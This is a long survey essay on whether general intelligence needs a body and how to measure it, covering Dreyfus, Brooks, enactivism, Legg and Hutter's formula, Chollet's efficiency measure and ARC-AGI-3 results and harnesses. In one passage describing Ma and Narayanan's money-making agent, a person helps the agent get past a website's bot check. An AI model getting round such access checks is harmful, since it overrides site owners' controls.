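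Polanyi's larger argument is that science depends on skill. Physicists learn to carry out experiments from people who already have the skill, because textbooks can't supply it. If scientists can't fully put such skills into words, then no collection of statements contains everything a science needs. Ryle, by contrast, thought we could in principle state why a skilled person succeeds, and he dismissed talk of "implicit" knowledge of rules as a dodge.

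The cyclist's formula poses a problem for anyone who uses Polanyi to argue against machine intelligence. The rider can't state it, but a physicist can, and an engineer could build it into a robot. So a machine may still be able to do what people can't put into words. Polanyi's examples support the development thesis for human beings, who mostly learn such skills by doing, but they lend less support to the other two theses.

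Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, also list the body among the ingredients of symphonies and complex scientific theories, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. This claim concerns exceptional achievements, so it doesn't show that ordinary general intelligence requires a body.

### Dreyfus on seeing what matters

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher influenced by Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, turned these ideas into a critique of AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he submitted the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of RAND's AI project considered it nonsense and didn't want it published, but it became, according to Fjelland, the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers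 Can't Do* (1972).

Any situation contains endless facts, and only a few of them matter. A waiter carrying soup across a crowded room has to notice a child about to run in front of him and ignore the curtains, unless they are on fire. A programmer could write a rule for picking out the relevant facts, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply the first, and so on, as in Ryle's regress. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they never start from neutral facts. The waiter has a body that can trip and burn, needs of his own, and an upbringing among people who eat in restaurants, so the child stands out to him at once. Computers have no body, childhood or culture, so Dreyfus concluded that they could not acquire intelligence.

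Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also described how adults acquire a skill. *Mind over Machine* (1986) divides the process into five stages, with learning to drive as one example.

| Stage | How the learner decides | A driver approaching a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules that ignore the context | Slows to the speed the instructor named |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues learned from experience | Listens to the engine as well as watching the dial |
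| Competent | Picks a goal and attends to what bears on it | Weighs being late against a wet road, then chooses a speed |
| Proficient | Grasps the situation at once, then works out a response | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Grasps the situation and the response together | Eases off without deliberating |

In the 1980s, companies were building expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. The Dreyfus brothers argued that these programs could not match the specialists. In their view, an expert who tries to state rules goes back to an earlier stage of learning the skill and, like someone describing how they walk, leaves out most of what they do.

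Dreyfus's argument about relevance supports the development thesis, because the waiter's upbringing taught him what to notice. It also supports the machinery thesis, because his present needs and vulnerable body still affect what stands out to him. The five stages support both theses less strongly, because a chess player can go through all of them. They show that expertise takes experience, but not that it takes a body.

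### What neural networks changed

Dreyfus was largely right about handwritten rules. The Cyc project tried to write down common sense as statements in formal logic. Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, reported that Cyc had well over a million such statements and was still nowhere near what a small child knows. It had fourteen senses of the word "in", and he thought none quite captured the ordinary meaning.

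Neural networks avoid this difficulty because they learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go from 150,000 human games and then by playing earlier versions of itself. Strong Go players often can say only that a position has "good shape", yet in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Fjelland, who defends Dreyfus, accepts that this showed computers can handle tacit knowledge. The argument that machines can't have such knowledge because nobody can write it down therefore applies only to programs whose rules people have to write.

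Fjelland replies that Go belongs to an idealised world of fixed rules, whereas people live in a social and physical one. He predicted that computers would not pass a full Turing test "because they are not in the world". In support, he described asking Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, so his prediction has failed, at least for short conversations.

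Fjelland also argued that computers cannot understand causes because they cannot intervene in the world. A physicist learns what causes what by changing one part of an apparatus and watching the rest, but a coding agent can do the same with a program. Learning about causes may well require action, but Fjelland doesn't show that the action has to be bodily.

Fjelland takes another example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist's patients keep getting worse. We understand why only when we learn that the psychiatrist's office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland thinks we understand the patients, as far as we can, because we too live in the world. Yet readers who have never been in a camp learn the missing fact from one sentence. The example shows that understanding needs context, and that words can provide some of it.

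Dreyfus gave a better answer to neural networks in the 1992 edition of his book, where he argued that a network would generalise from experience as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people find some of them natural because of how they live. A language model acquires second-hand at least part of this sense of which patterns matter, from billions of sentences written by people who have bodies. Dreyfus's remaining argument is that this second-hand sense will fail in situations unlike any that people have written about. Researchers can test that prediction, but the result is uncertain.

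### Brooks: the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks reached a similar position by building robots. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that evolution spent most of its time on creatures that could move, sense their surroundings and stay alive, and that language and expert reasoning appeared very late. He inferred that perception and action are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. So he thought engineers should start by building simple but complete creatures and then add to them.

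Earlier, conventional robots crossed a room by building an internal map, planning a route on it and then moving, which went wrong if someone shifted a chair. Brooks gave his robots layers of simple behaviour that ran at the same time. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central map to go out of date because it kept sensing the room. Brooks described this as using the world as its own model.

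The evolutionary argument was right that perception and action would be hard to engineer. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that chess and mathematics are easy for computers compared with grasping an object. But language models have since become very good at mathematics without first learning to control a body. Engineers can therefore produce abilities in a different order from the one in which they evolved, which weakens Brooks's support for the development thesis.

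The argument about maps supports the machinery thesis, since the robot's sensors, wheels and surroundings do work that a planner would otherwise do. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, report Brooks's view as the claim that intelligence strictly needs only perception and action, while internal models just make it more practical. That claim is too strong for general intelligence. A carpenter designing a staircase for an unbuilt house can't inspect the house, and a biologist can't look at the result of an experiment she hasn't run. They need some way of representing what isn't there. When something is there, looking again is often better than remembering, but this doesn't require a body. A coding agent can reread a file before editing it instead of relying on its memory of the contents.

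### The enactive view: something at stake

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the *enactive* approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They described cognition as something living beings do as they deal with their surroundings, and denied that a mind works by building an inner copy of a ready-made world. Varela had already worked with the biologist Humberto Maturana on *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing keeps producing the parts it is made of. Thompson and other enactivists later combined autopoiesis with the enactive approach to explain why anything matters to an organism.

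Enactivists see a simple form of cognition in the way a bacterium swims towards sugar. The bacterium uses sugar as food to keep rebuilding itself, and it will die if it stops. Some surroundings are therefore good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks of them, and its swimming responds to this difference. If all cognition is activity of this kind, a system with nothing at stake has no cognition of its own, and its results matter only to the people who use it.

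*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* applies this view to machines. It describes embodiment as an organism's dependence on its environment, so the environment matters to the organism. Engineers would have to recreate that dependence to give AGI the autonomy people want, and such a machine might be impossible to build or hard to control.

The enactive view is the most demanding version of the machinery thesis. An ordinary robot doesn't meet its requirements, because a robot doesn't produce its own parts and loses nothing that matters to it when its battery runs out. Stephen Hawking met them fully because he was a living organism, so his case is an objection to requiring movement but not to the enactive view.

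Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a complex and changing environment. They think a digital agent could become intelligent too if engineers gave it a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment. An enactivist would object that the goal would still belong to the engineers. But if general intelligence is the capacity to do well on many kinds of problem, it isn't clear why it should matter whose goal it is, since a chess program with no stake in the game can still beat a person who badly wants to win.

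Stakes more plausibly matter for choosing problems than for solving them. The flatworm biologist dropped her first question because she cared about finding out how heads regrow and saw that answering it wouldn't tell her. Perhaps a system that cares about nothing could not choose problems well. That would connect the enactive view with research programmes, though enactivists would have to show that only a living thing can keep track of whether a question is worth asking.

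### Recent claims that a body is necessary

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human behaviour is continuous with the clever behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees. They also expect an agent to come to understand its surroundings by exploring them, changing them and experiencing the consequences. They suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may turn it into actual general intelligence.

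The argument from known examples is weak. Every agreed case of intelligence is also made of living cells and descended from other animals, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires either. The argument from exploration is better, and it supports the development thesis. Kremelberg defends the same thesis in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, citing evidence from neuroscience that human language and abstract thought draw on the brain's systems for movement and perception. If adults still use those systems when they think, the evidence also gives some support to the machinery thesis. But the evidence is about human brains, and Kremelberg concedes that a body may be an efficient way to give a machine's symbols meaning rather than a necessary one.

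Tan and Jaiswal (2023) state the skill thesis most clearly, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They argue that because there is no agreed test for AGI, a system will count as AGI only when it convinces people. In their view, neither superhuman chess nor broad success in written examinations did so. Even written tests of common sense leave out most of what makes real situations hard. Someone who asks "Can I eat this banana?" may need to know whether it is ripe, whether it is made of wax, who owns it and whether the meal has started. Tan and Jaiswal predict that most discerning AI researchers will not be fully convinced until an AI has successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for a long time.

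This describes an indicator more than a criterion, because it concerns what convinces researchers rather than what general intelligence requires. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, have since accepted that machines have general intelligence without any demonstration by a robot. Chess and written tests failed to convince people, but that doesn't mean only a robot could. Years of reliable work on unfamiliar problems in software might convince them too.

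Tan and Jaiswal have a stronger argument against the view that movement belongs to robotics and not to intelligence. If movement can be excluded, they reply, then so can vision and language, until only abstract planning is left. Even planning depends on physical facts, since a robot can't plan a route without information about what it can fit under and whether the floor will hold it. This is a good reason to include problems about the physical world in a test, but less clearly a reason to require the system to carry out the solution itself.

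Ben Goertzel argued in 2004 that AGI did not need a body in principle, but that a body was so useful that trying to build AGI without one would be foolish. Controlling a body teaches planning, self-control and the meaning of words such as "through" all at once. He wanted machines to have bodies and also to learn from conversation and from facts people give them. For example, a system might be told that after Ben gives Izabela a ball, Izabela has it. It could then learn from experience that Ben no longer has the ball, but that he would still have a cold after giving her one.

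Goertzel's practical argument is somewhat weaker than it was. He expected teaching by conversation alone to be painfully slow, and he thought learning common sense from the internet was circular, because a system would need common sense to understand the text. Language models got much further with this problem than he expected, by learning language and a good deal of common sense together. But they needed far more text than any person reads, so learning through a body may still be more efficient.

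### Grounding without a body

Words need a connection to the things they are about, and philosophers call this connection *grounding*. A system that knows the word "apple" only through other words seems to lack something that anyone who has bitten into an apple has. Kremelberg thinks the body supplies the connection. Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body, by which they mean a presence in physical space.

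They define intelligence by four traits, which they derive from five established definitions:

- *Motivation* is having a goal and being able to tell better states from worse ones.
- *Prediction* is anticipating what comes next.
- *Understanding causality* is knowing which actions produce which changes.
- *Learning from experience* is using past results to do better.

Anything with all four traits counts as intelligent. On this account, prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistical patterns. The other three traits do need it, because an agent has to connect its symbols with states of its environment to know which states are better and what its actions change. But the environment can be digital as long as it responds consistently, so a system without a body could have all four traits and be intelligent.

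The conclusion follows from the definition, so critics have to dispute the definition. Ma and Narayanan say that creating new goals autonomously is a human trait and not part of intelligence, and that a program that only follows instructions could be intelligent. Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes choosing one's own questions will disagree, as will enactivists, who think motivation requires having something at stake.

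To illustrate such an intelligence, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A cooperative person sets its goals and helps with occasional tasks, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but contributes no ideas. Told to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline, the agent sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in and does more of the most profitable work. The example makes it plausible that an agent could do a lot of intelligent work without a body. It can't show that such an agent would succeed, because they assume that engineers have built it well enough.

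They also answer the objection, which they associate with Dreyfus, that digital symbols are too coarse to capture a continuous world. A computer can reconstruct a continuous signal from separate samples if it takes them at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. People hear sounds up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so slightly more than 40,000 samples a second capture everything they can hear. This answers the complaint about detail but doesn't address Dreyfus's main worry, which was how a system picks out the details that matter.

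Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, and they concede that a body may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition. But they argue that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. That may be true of intelligence as such, but it is harder to accept for general intelligence, because so many of the problems people face involve objects that fall, bend, spill or break.

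### Simulated bodies and computer interfaces

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a body. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings, have a body with physical constraints and keep an identity over time. Ma and Narayanan count anything without a presence in physical space as digital and therefore not embodied. A simulated animal in a simulated forest could be embodied under the first definition but not under the second.

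The development thesis allows a simulated body if the simulation is good enough, because the learner needs consistent feedback on its actions. Goertzel thought that simulated worlds could teach spatial relations and self-control, but that they were too simple to replace data from the real world. An agent that types commands and reads results through a computer interface also gets feedback. This can teach it to find its mistakes, but gives it no experience of weight or balance. An agent with only such an interface would have to learn what "heavy" means from text, pictures or measurements.

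A simulation can test whether a system plans and coordinates movements well, but it can't fully replace a test in the real world, which contains things the programmers didn't think to include. Tan and Jaiswal count virtual environments as a form of embodiment, but they ask for a physical robot to convince people. The skill thesis requires the ability to use a body, not permanent possession of one, so an interface to a robot would be enough. A model that had never had a body would have the required skill if it could connect to an unfamiliar robot arm and soon use it to sort boards.

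Whether something else could substitute for a physical body under the machinery thesis depends on the version of the thesis. Brooks's argument requires surroundings that a system can check as it acts, which a simulation or a folder of files can provide. Dreyfus would want a body enough like ours that the same things stand out to the system, so a simulation would have to reproduce human needs and vulnerabilities as well as limbs. Enactivists would reject both substitutes because neither gives the system a life to maintain. For example, a simulated bacterium that runs out of simulated sugar does not die, because it was never alive.

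Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent would be a harder case for enactivists with one change. In the original story, computing power and electricity cost it almost nothing. If it instead had to pay for both out of its earnings or shut down for good, it would depend on its environment to keep existing, as the bacterium does, though it still would not produce its own parts. Enactivists would then have to explain why producing its own parts matters for intelligence and not just for being alive.

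## The view that learning ability is the measure

Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent improves by learning from its results. Some researchers think intelligence is this kind of improvement. They don't define it by a list of skills, because engineers can build in any particular skill, or train it with millions of examples, without making the system able to learn the next one. They judge a system by how well it copes with something new.

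On this view, the three disputed abilities are mostly products of intelligence. A nurse's intuition comes from years of watching patients, and a carpenter's touch from years of handling boards. A finished research programme is also a product, and a strong indicator of intelligence, since nobody could complete one without learning a great deal. A machine could lack all three and still be generally intelligent if it could acquire them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's old formula for this idea, "the capacity to acquire capacity". It adds that people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot.

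### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a formal definition that would cover human intelligence and every other possible kind. They score an agent by how much reward it can expect in every environment that a computer program could describe:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *Υ*(*π*) is the intelligence of the agent *π*, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
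- *μ* is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sign Σ means that the formula adds up the results for all environments.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

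Suppose there were only three environments: a lever that gives a reward when the agent pulls it, a maze, and a simulated carpentry workshop. Real environments would need far longer programs, but small numbers make the sum easy to follow.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
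| Workshop | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |

The specialist can only pull levers, yet it scores higher than an agent that does fairly well everywhere, because the lever environment has more weight than the other two combined. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems right, because even if assuming simple explanations first may be a good way to learn, it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more.

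The formula is also hard to turn into a test, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype that only estimates the score. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe took a related approach. The AGI Society describes it as a test that generates new interactive environments and accommodates agents of different levels and speeds.

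### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose a language has built-in commands for gravity, friction and wood grain but needs a longer program to describe a lever that pays out. The workshop might then have complexity 1 and the lever complexity 3. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.4375, so the all-rounder now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed.

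Mathematicians often treat this dependence as harmless because a program of fixed length can translate between two languages, so the choice of language changes any complexity by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is good enough for predicting a sequence, where a different language adds only a limited number of errors. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the complexity is an exponent, so a translation program of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The choice of language could therefore determine whether physical environments dominate the score or count for almost nothing.

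Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the language can bring AIXI's score as close as one likes to the minimum. AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter designed to do as well as possible by this kind of measure. A change of language can also bring the score of any agent that a computer could run close to the maximum, even if the agent only presses the same button for ever.

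Acting is riskier than predicting because a bad starting assumption can keep an agent from getting the evidence that would correct it. A weather forecaster who starts with a silly theory still sees tomorrow's weather and can revise the theory. An agent that starts out convinced that every door but one leads to disaster will never open the others, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

One could look for a "natural" language, for instance by requiring that it translate easily into some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. Choosing one that makes the laws of physics short would give bodily tasks more weight. That may be sensible for people who live on Earth, but it is a judgment about which problems matter, and it can't be derived from the formula. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this by noting that an agent that starts with plenty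 of knowledge about Earth will do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

### The cost of a skill

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, counts what it took to get a skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the knowledge built into the system before it starts. Generalisation is difficult when the new tasks are very unlike the practice ones. A rough version for a single task is:

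efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn to tell which boards will split, and both get nine out of ten right on kinds of wood they have never seen. Both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but system A needs 100 units of practice and system B needs 1,900. Suppose also that each system's efficiency is 1,000 divided by the sum of its starting knowledge and practice. A scores 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 and B scores 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5, so A is ten times as efficient, although an examiner who tested only their skill would find no difference.

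A third system, C, reaches the same skill after only 50 units of practice because its engineers gave it 1,950 units of knowledge about wood. It scores 0.5, the same as B, though it would rank first if only practice counted. This is why Chollet wants to control for both practice and prior knowledge. Both are hard to measure, since his formal version uses the same mathematics of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, and nobody has a way to measure how much a carpenter knows.

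Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence always applies to some range of tasks, and that for general AI it should be the human range. This leaves open what that range includes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Humans can learn carpentry, and they can learn to run a laboratory for ten years. Taken literally, the definition requires a machine to be able to learn these skills, though not to have them already, and a machine without hands would find it hard to meet that requirement for carpentry.

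*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, supports Chollet's definition but expresses doubt that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. On this reading, learning efficiency is an indicator of intelligence but not the whole of it.

Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has to act without knowing everything relevant or working out every consequence. AIXI doesn't qualify, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang's definition also comes closer than the others to making intuition a criterion. A nurse often has to call the doctor before the test results arrive, and a system that could only reason slowly towards certainty would be too late to help her patient. Still, Wang's definition requires good judgment in the time available, and a system that could list all its reasons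 would meet it as well as one that relied on intuition.

### ARC-AGI-3

In Chollet's first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, people and machines saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The third test, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games. In the format *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

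The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. A player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They also checked that no two games were too alike, by testing whether one program could solve both with much less code than two separate programs would need. The games don't advance until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The test leaves out bodily skill almost as completely as Turing's typed questions do.

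To set the human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and a game could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this threshold, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

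The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides that by the AI's number, and squares the result. If the median is 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets (10/20)² = 25%. If it took 100, it gets 1%. An AI that tries everything until something works therefore scores very little even when it wins. Later levels count for more, and a cap keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the total.

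According to the revised figures in the April version of the paper, the best score at release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5, so the next generation did no better. Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

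Astra was efficient as well as successful. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the more favourable set-up, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, the foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

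### Two harnesses

The two set-ups differed in their *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit the model's working memory. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even with its reasoning setting turned off.

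Most of the gap therefore seems to be due to memory. OpenAI had found the same pattern in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests itself.

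Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is better evidence of how well it learns a new game. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that lets the model do the same makes the comparison fairer. For comparing models under identical conditions, the lower score of 62.7% is better. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

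A harness can also contain human insight into the games, which would spoil the test. In early trials, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had probably supplied much of the insight for the games the model could play with the harness. By contrast, preserving a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

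### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed and predictable, and the foundation designs its tests to find the remaining gap between machines and people. Such a test is much more informative when a machine fails it, because failure at a simple new game shows that something is missing, while a machine that succeeds may still lack abilities the game doesn't require.

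This is clearest for setting goals, one of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. The player has to discover what counts as winning, which is harder than following instructions, but the designers have already decided the answer. Nobody had decided what the flatworm biologist should try to find out. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would be closer to her work.

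*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry, that the tests measure a talent for one class of puzzle. The November results support this worry. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are based on the same definition of intelligence, yet anyone who used the first to predict this model's score on the second would have badly overestimated it.

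The action count also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition puts in the denominator. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, but the count starts when the game starts, so it excludes everything the model learned in training. The foundation tries to solve this by making the games so new that earlier experience is little help. It believes this protection eventually failed for the first two ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the tests' own number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that it had seen many similar puzzles. For this reason, the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

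A system can use actions efficiently and still be expensive to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Does slow learning count against a machine?

Chen and colleagues, who judge intelligence by existing abilities, reply that an ability counts just as much if it took a long time to acquire. Someone who needed ten years to become fluent in Italian is as fluent as someone who needed two. Joscha Bach's demand for learning from far less text instead supports measuring intelligence by the ability to learn.

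Even the oldest ARC-AGI test is still hard by Bach's standard. Leading models score 98.5% on it after training on enormous amounts of other material. CompressARC, which won an award from ARC Prize in 2025, learns from one puzzle at a time with no previous training or outside data, and scores between 20% and 34%. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. He argues that the test remains unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from little data.

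People also start with an advantage, because evolution gave infants a brain that readily picks out objects and faces. Chollet's formula would count this against them as a prior, but nobody knows how much weight it should have, so it is hard to say how much better a child learns than a language model. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the question by relying on knowledge that people and models both already have.

Slow training is different from slow learning on a new problem. Astra needed a vast amount of training but then learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. General intelligence includes doing well on unfamiliar problems, so only slow learning on a new problem counts directly against a machine. Chen and colleagues are right about Italian, but a system that needed a million examples for each of its past skills may well need a million for the next. The biologist may have only a few dozen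 experiments to learn from, because nobody has done any others yet.

### Learning that lasts

Other critics ask for learning that persists after training. A model's internal settings are normally fixed when a company releases it. What it learns during a game stays in its notes and conversation record, which are lost to the next session unless someone saves them. Hendrycks and colleagues include the ability to store new memories in their score, but ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests it. Players must remember earlier levels of the same game, but the designers made the games as different as they could, so playing many of them won't necessarily make a player better at a new one.

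*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates the useful structure a system has already acquired from the rate at which it acquires more. It defines the rate as the gain in useful structure divided by the energy used for learning. A model with fixed settings has stopped learning, so its current rate is zero, but it keeps its structure and therefore the intelligence it already has. A strict learning theorist might conclude instead that such a model has no intelligence at all.

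Henry Molaison's case supports that distinction. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events. Two years later he still scored above average on an intelligence test. If he was generally intelligent, remembering new events is not a criterion of general intelligence. But he could still learn in some ways. Over several days of practice he became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before. A model with fixed settings and no saved notes doesn't improve even in this way.

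## The view that the standard includes the best human achievements

A test such as ARC-AGI-3 shows how well a system learns within a few hours. Some people want a standard that also covers the best human achievements, which take much longer. They argue that humans are the measure of general intelligence, and that humans have produced the theory of relativity and the novels of George Eliot. In their view, a machine that passed every exam but could never produce anything of that kind would fall short of human intelligence.

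This view requires both sustained work and exceptional results. *Sustained work* means staying with a problem for years and changing course when the evidence requires it. *Exceptional results* are those that very few people ever achieve. A biologist who studies flatworms in this way does sustained work even if nobody outside her field hears of her, and a mathematician might get an exceptional result in a single weekend. The case for requiring sustained work is much stronger than the case for requiring exceptional results.

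### What short tests leave out

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a top student who could predict what his examiners would ask. When he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book and found it very hard to question what he had learned, neither of which his examinations had tested.

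Some physicists say much the same about AI. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* (Will AI achieve a breakthrough in physics?) reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that its answers exposed small errors in some experts' own solutions. The physicist Suvrat Raju still thinks current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth researching. The score doesn't test this, because people chose all fifty questions. John Sous of Yale University expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that interesting physics starts when researchers meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

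OpenAI also expects people to keep choosing the questions, writing in a statement of its plans that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This is weak evidence that machines lack the ability to choose, because OpenAI may be expressing more a hope about who stays in charge than a prediction about what machines can't do.

Short tests also end before a failure can become serious. A biologist who gets another bad result after three years on a question has to decide whether the experiment, the method or the question itself is at fault. Her reputation and her grant depend on one of the answers. An hour-long problem can't put anyone in that position. This is the best argument for including sustained work, and it doesn't require her work to be exceptional.

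### Paid work as the standard

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took this to mean that the company wanted machines smarter than people. The definition is demanding in one way, since nobody is better than other people at most kinds of work. But research is a small share of paid work, so a system could meet the definition without being able to do research. It is also unclear whether physical work counts.

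Rebecca Johnson mainly objects in Information Age that the definition contains a value judgment. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and it leaves out much care and ethical judgment. A change in the labour market could therefore make a machine count as AGI even if the machine stayed the same. OpenAI seems to rely on the term less now. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published in April give AGI less weight than the charter did.

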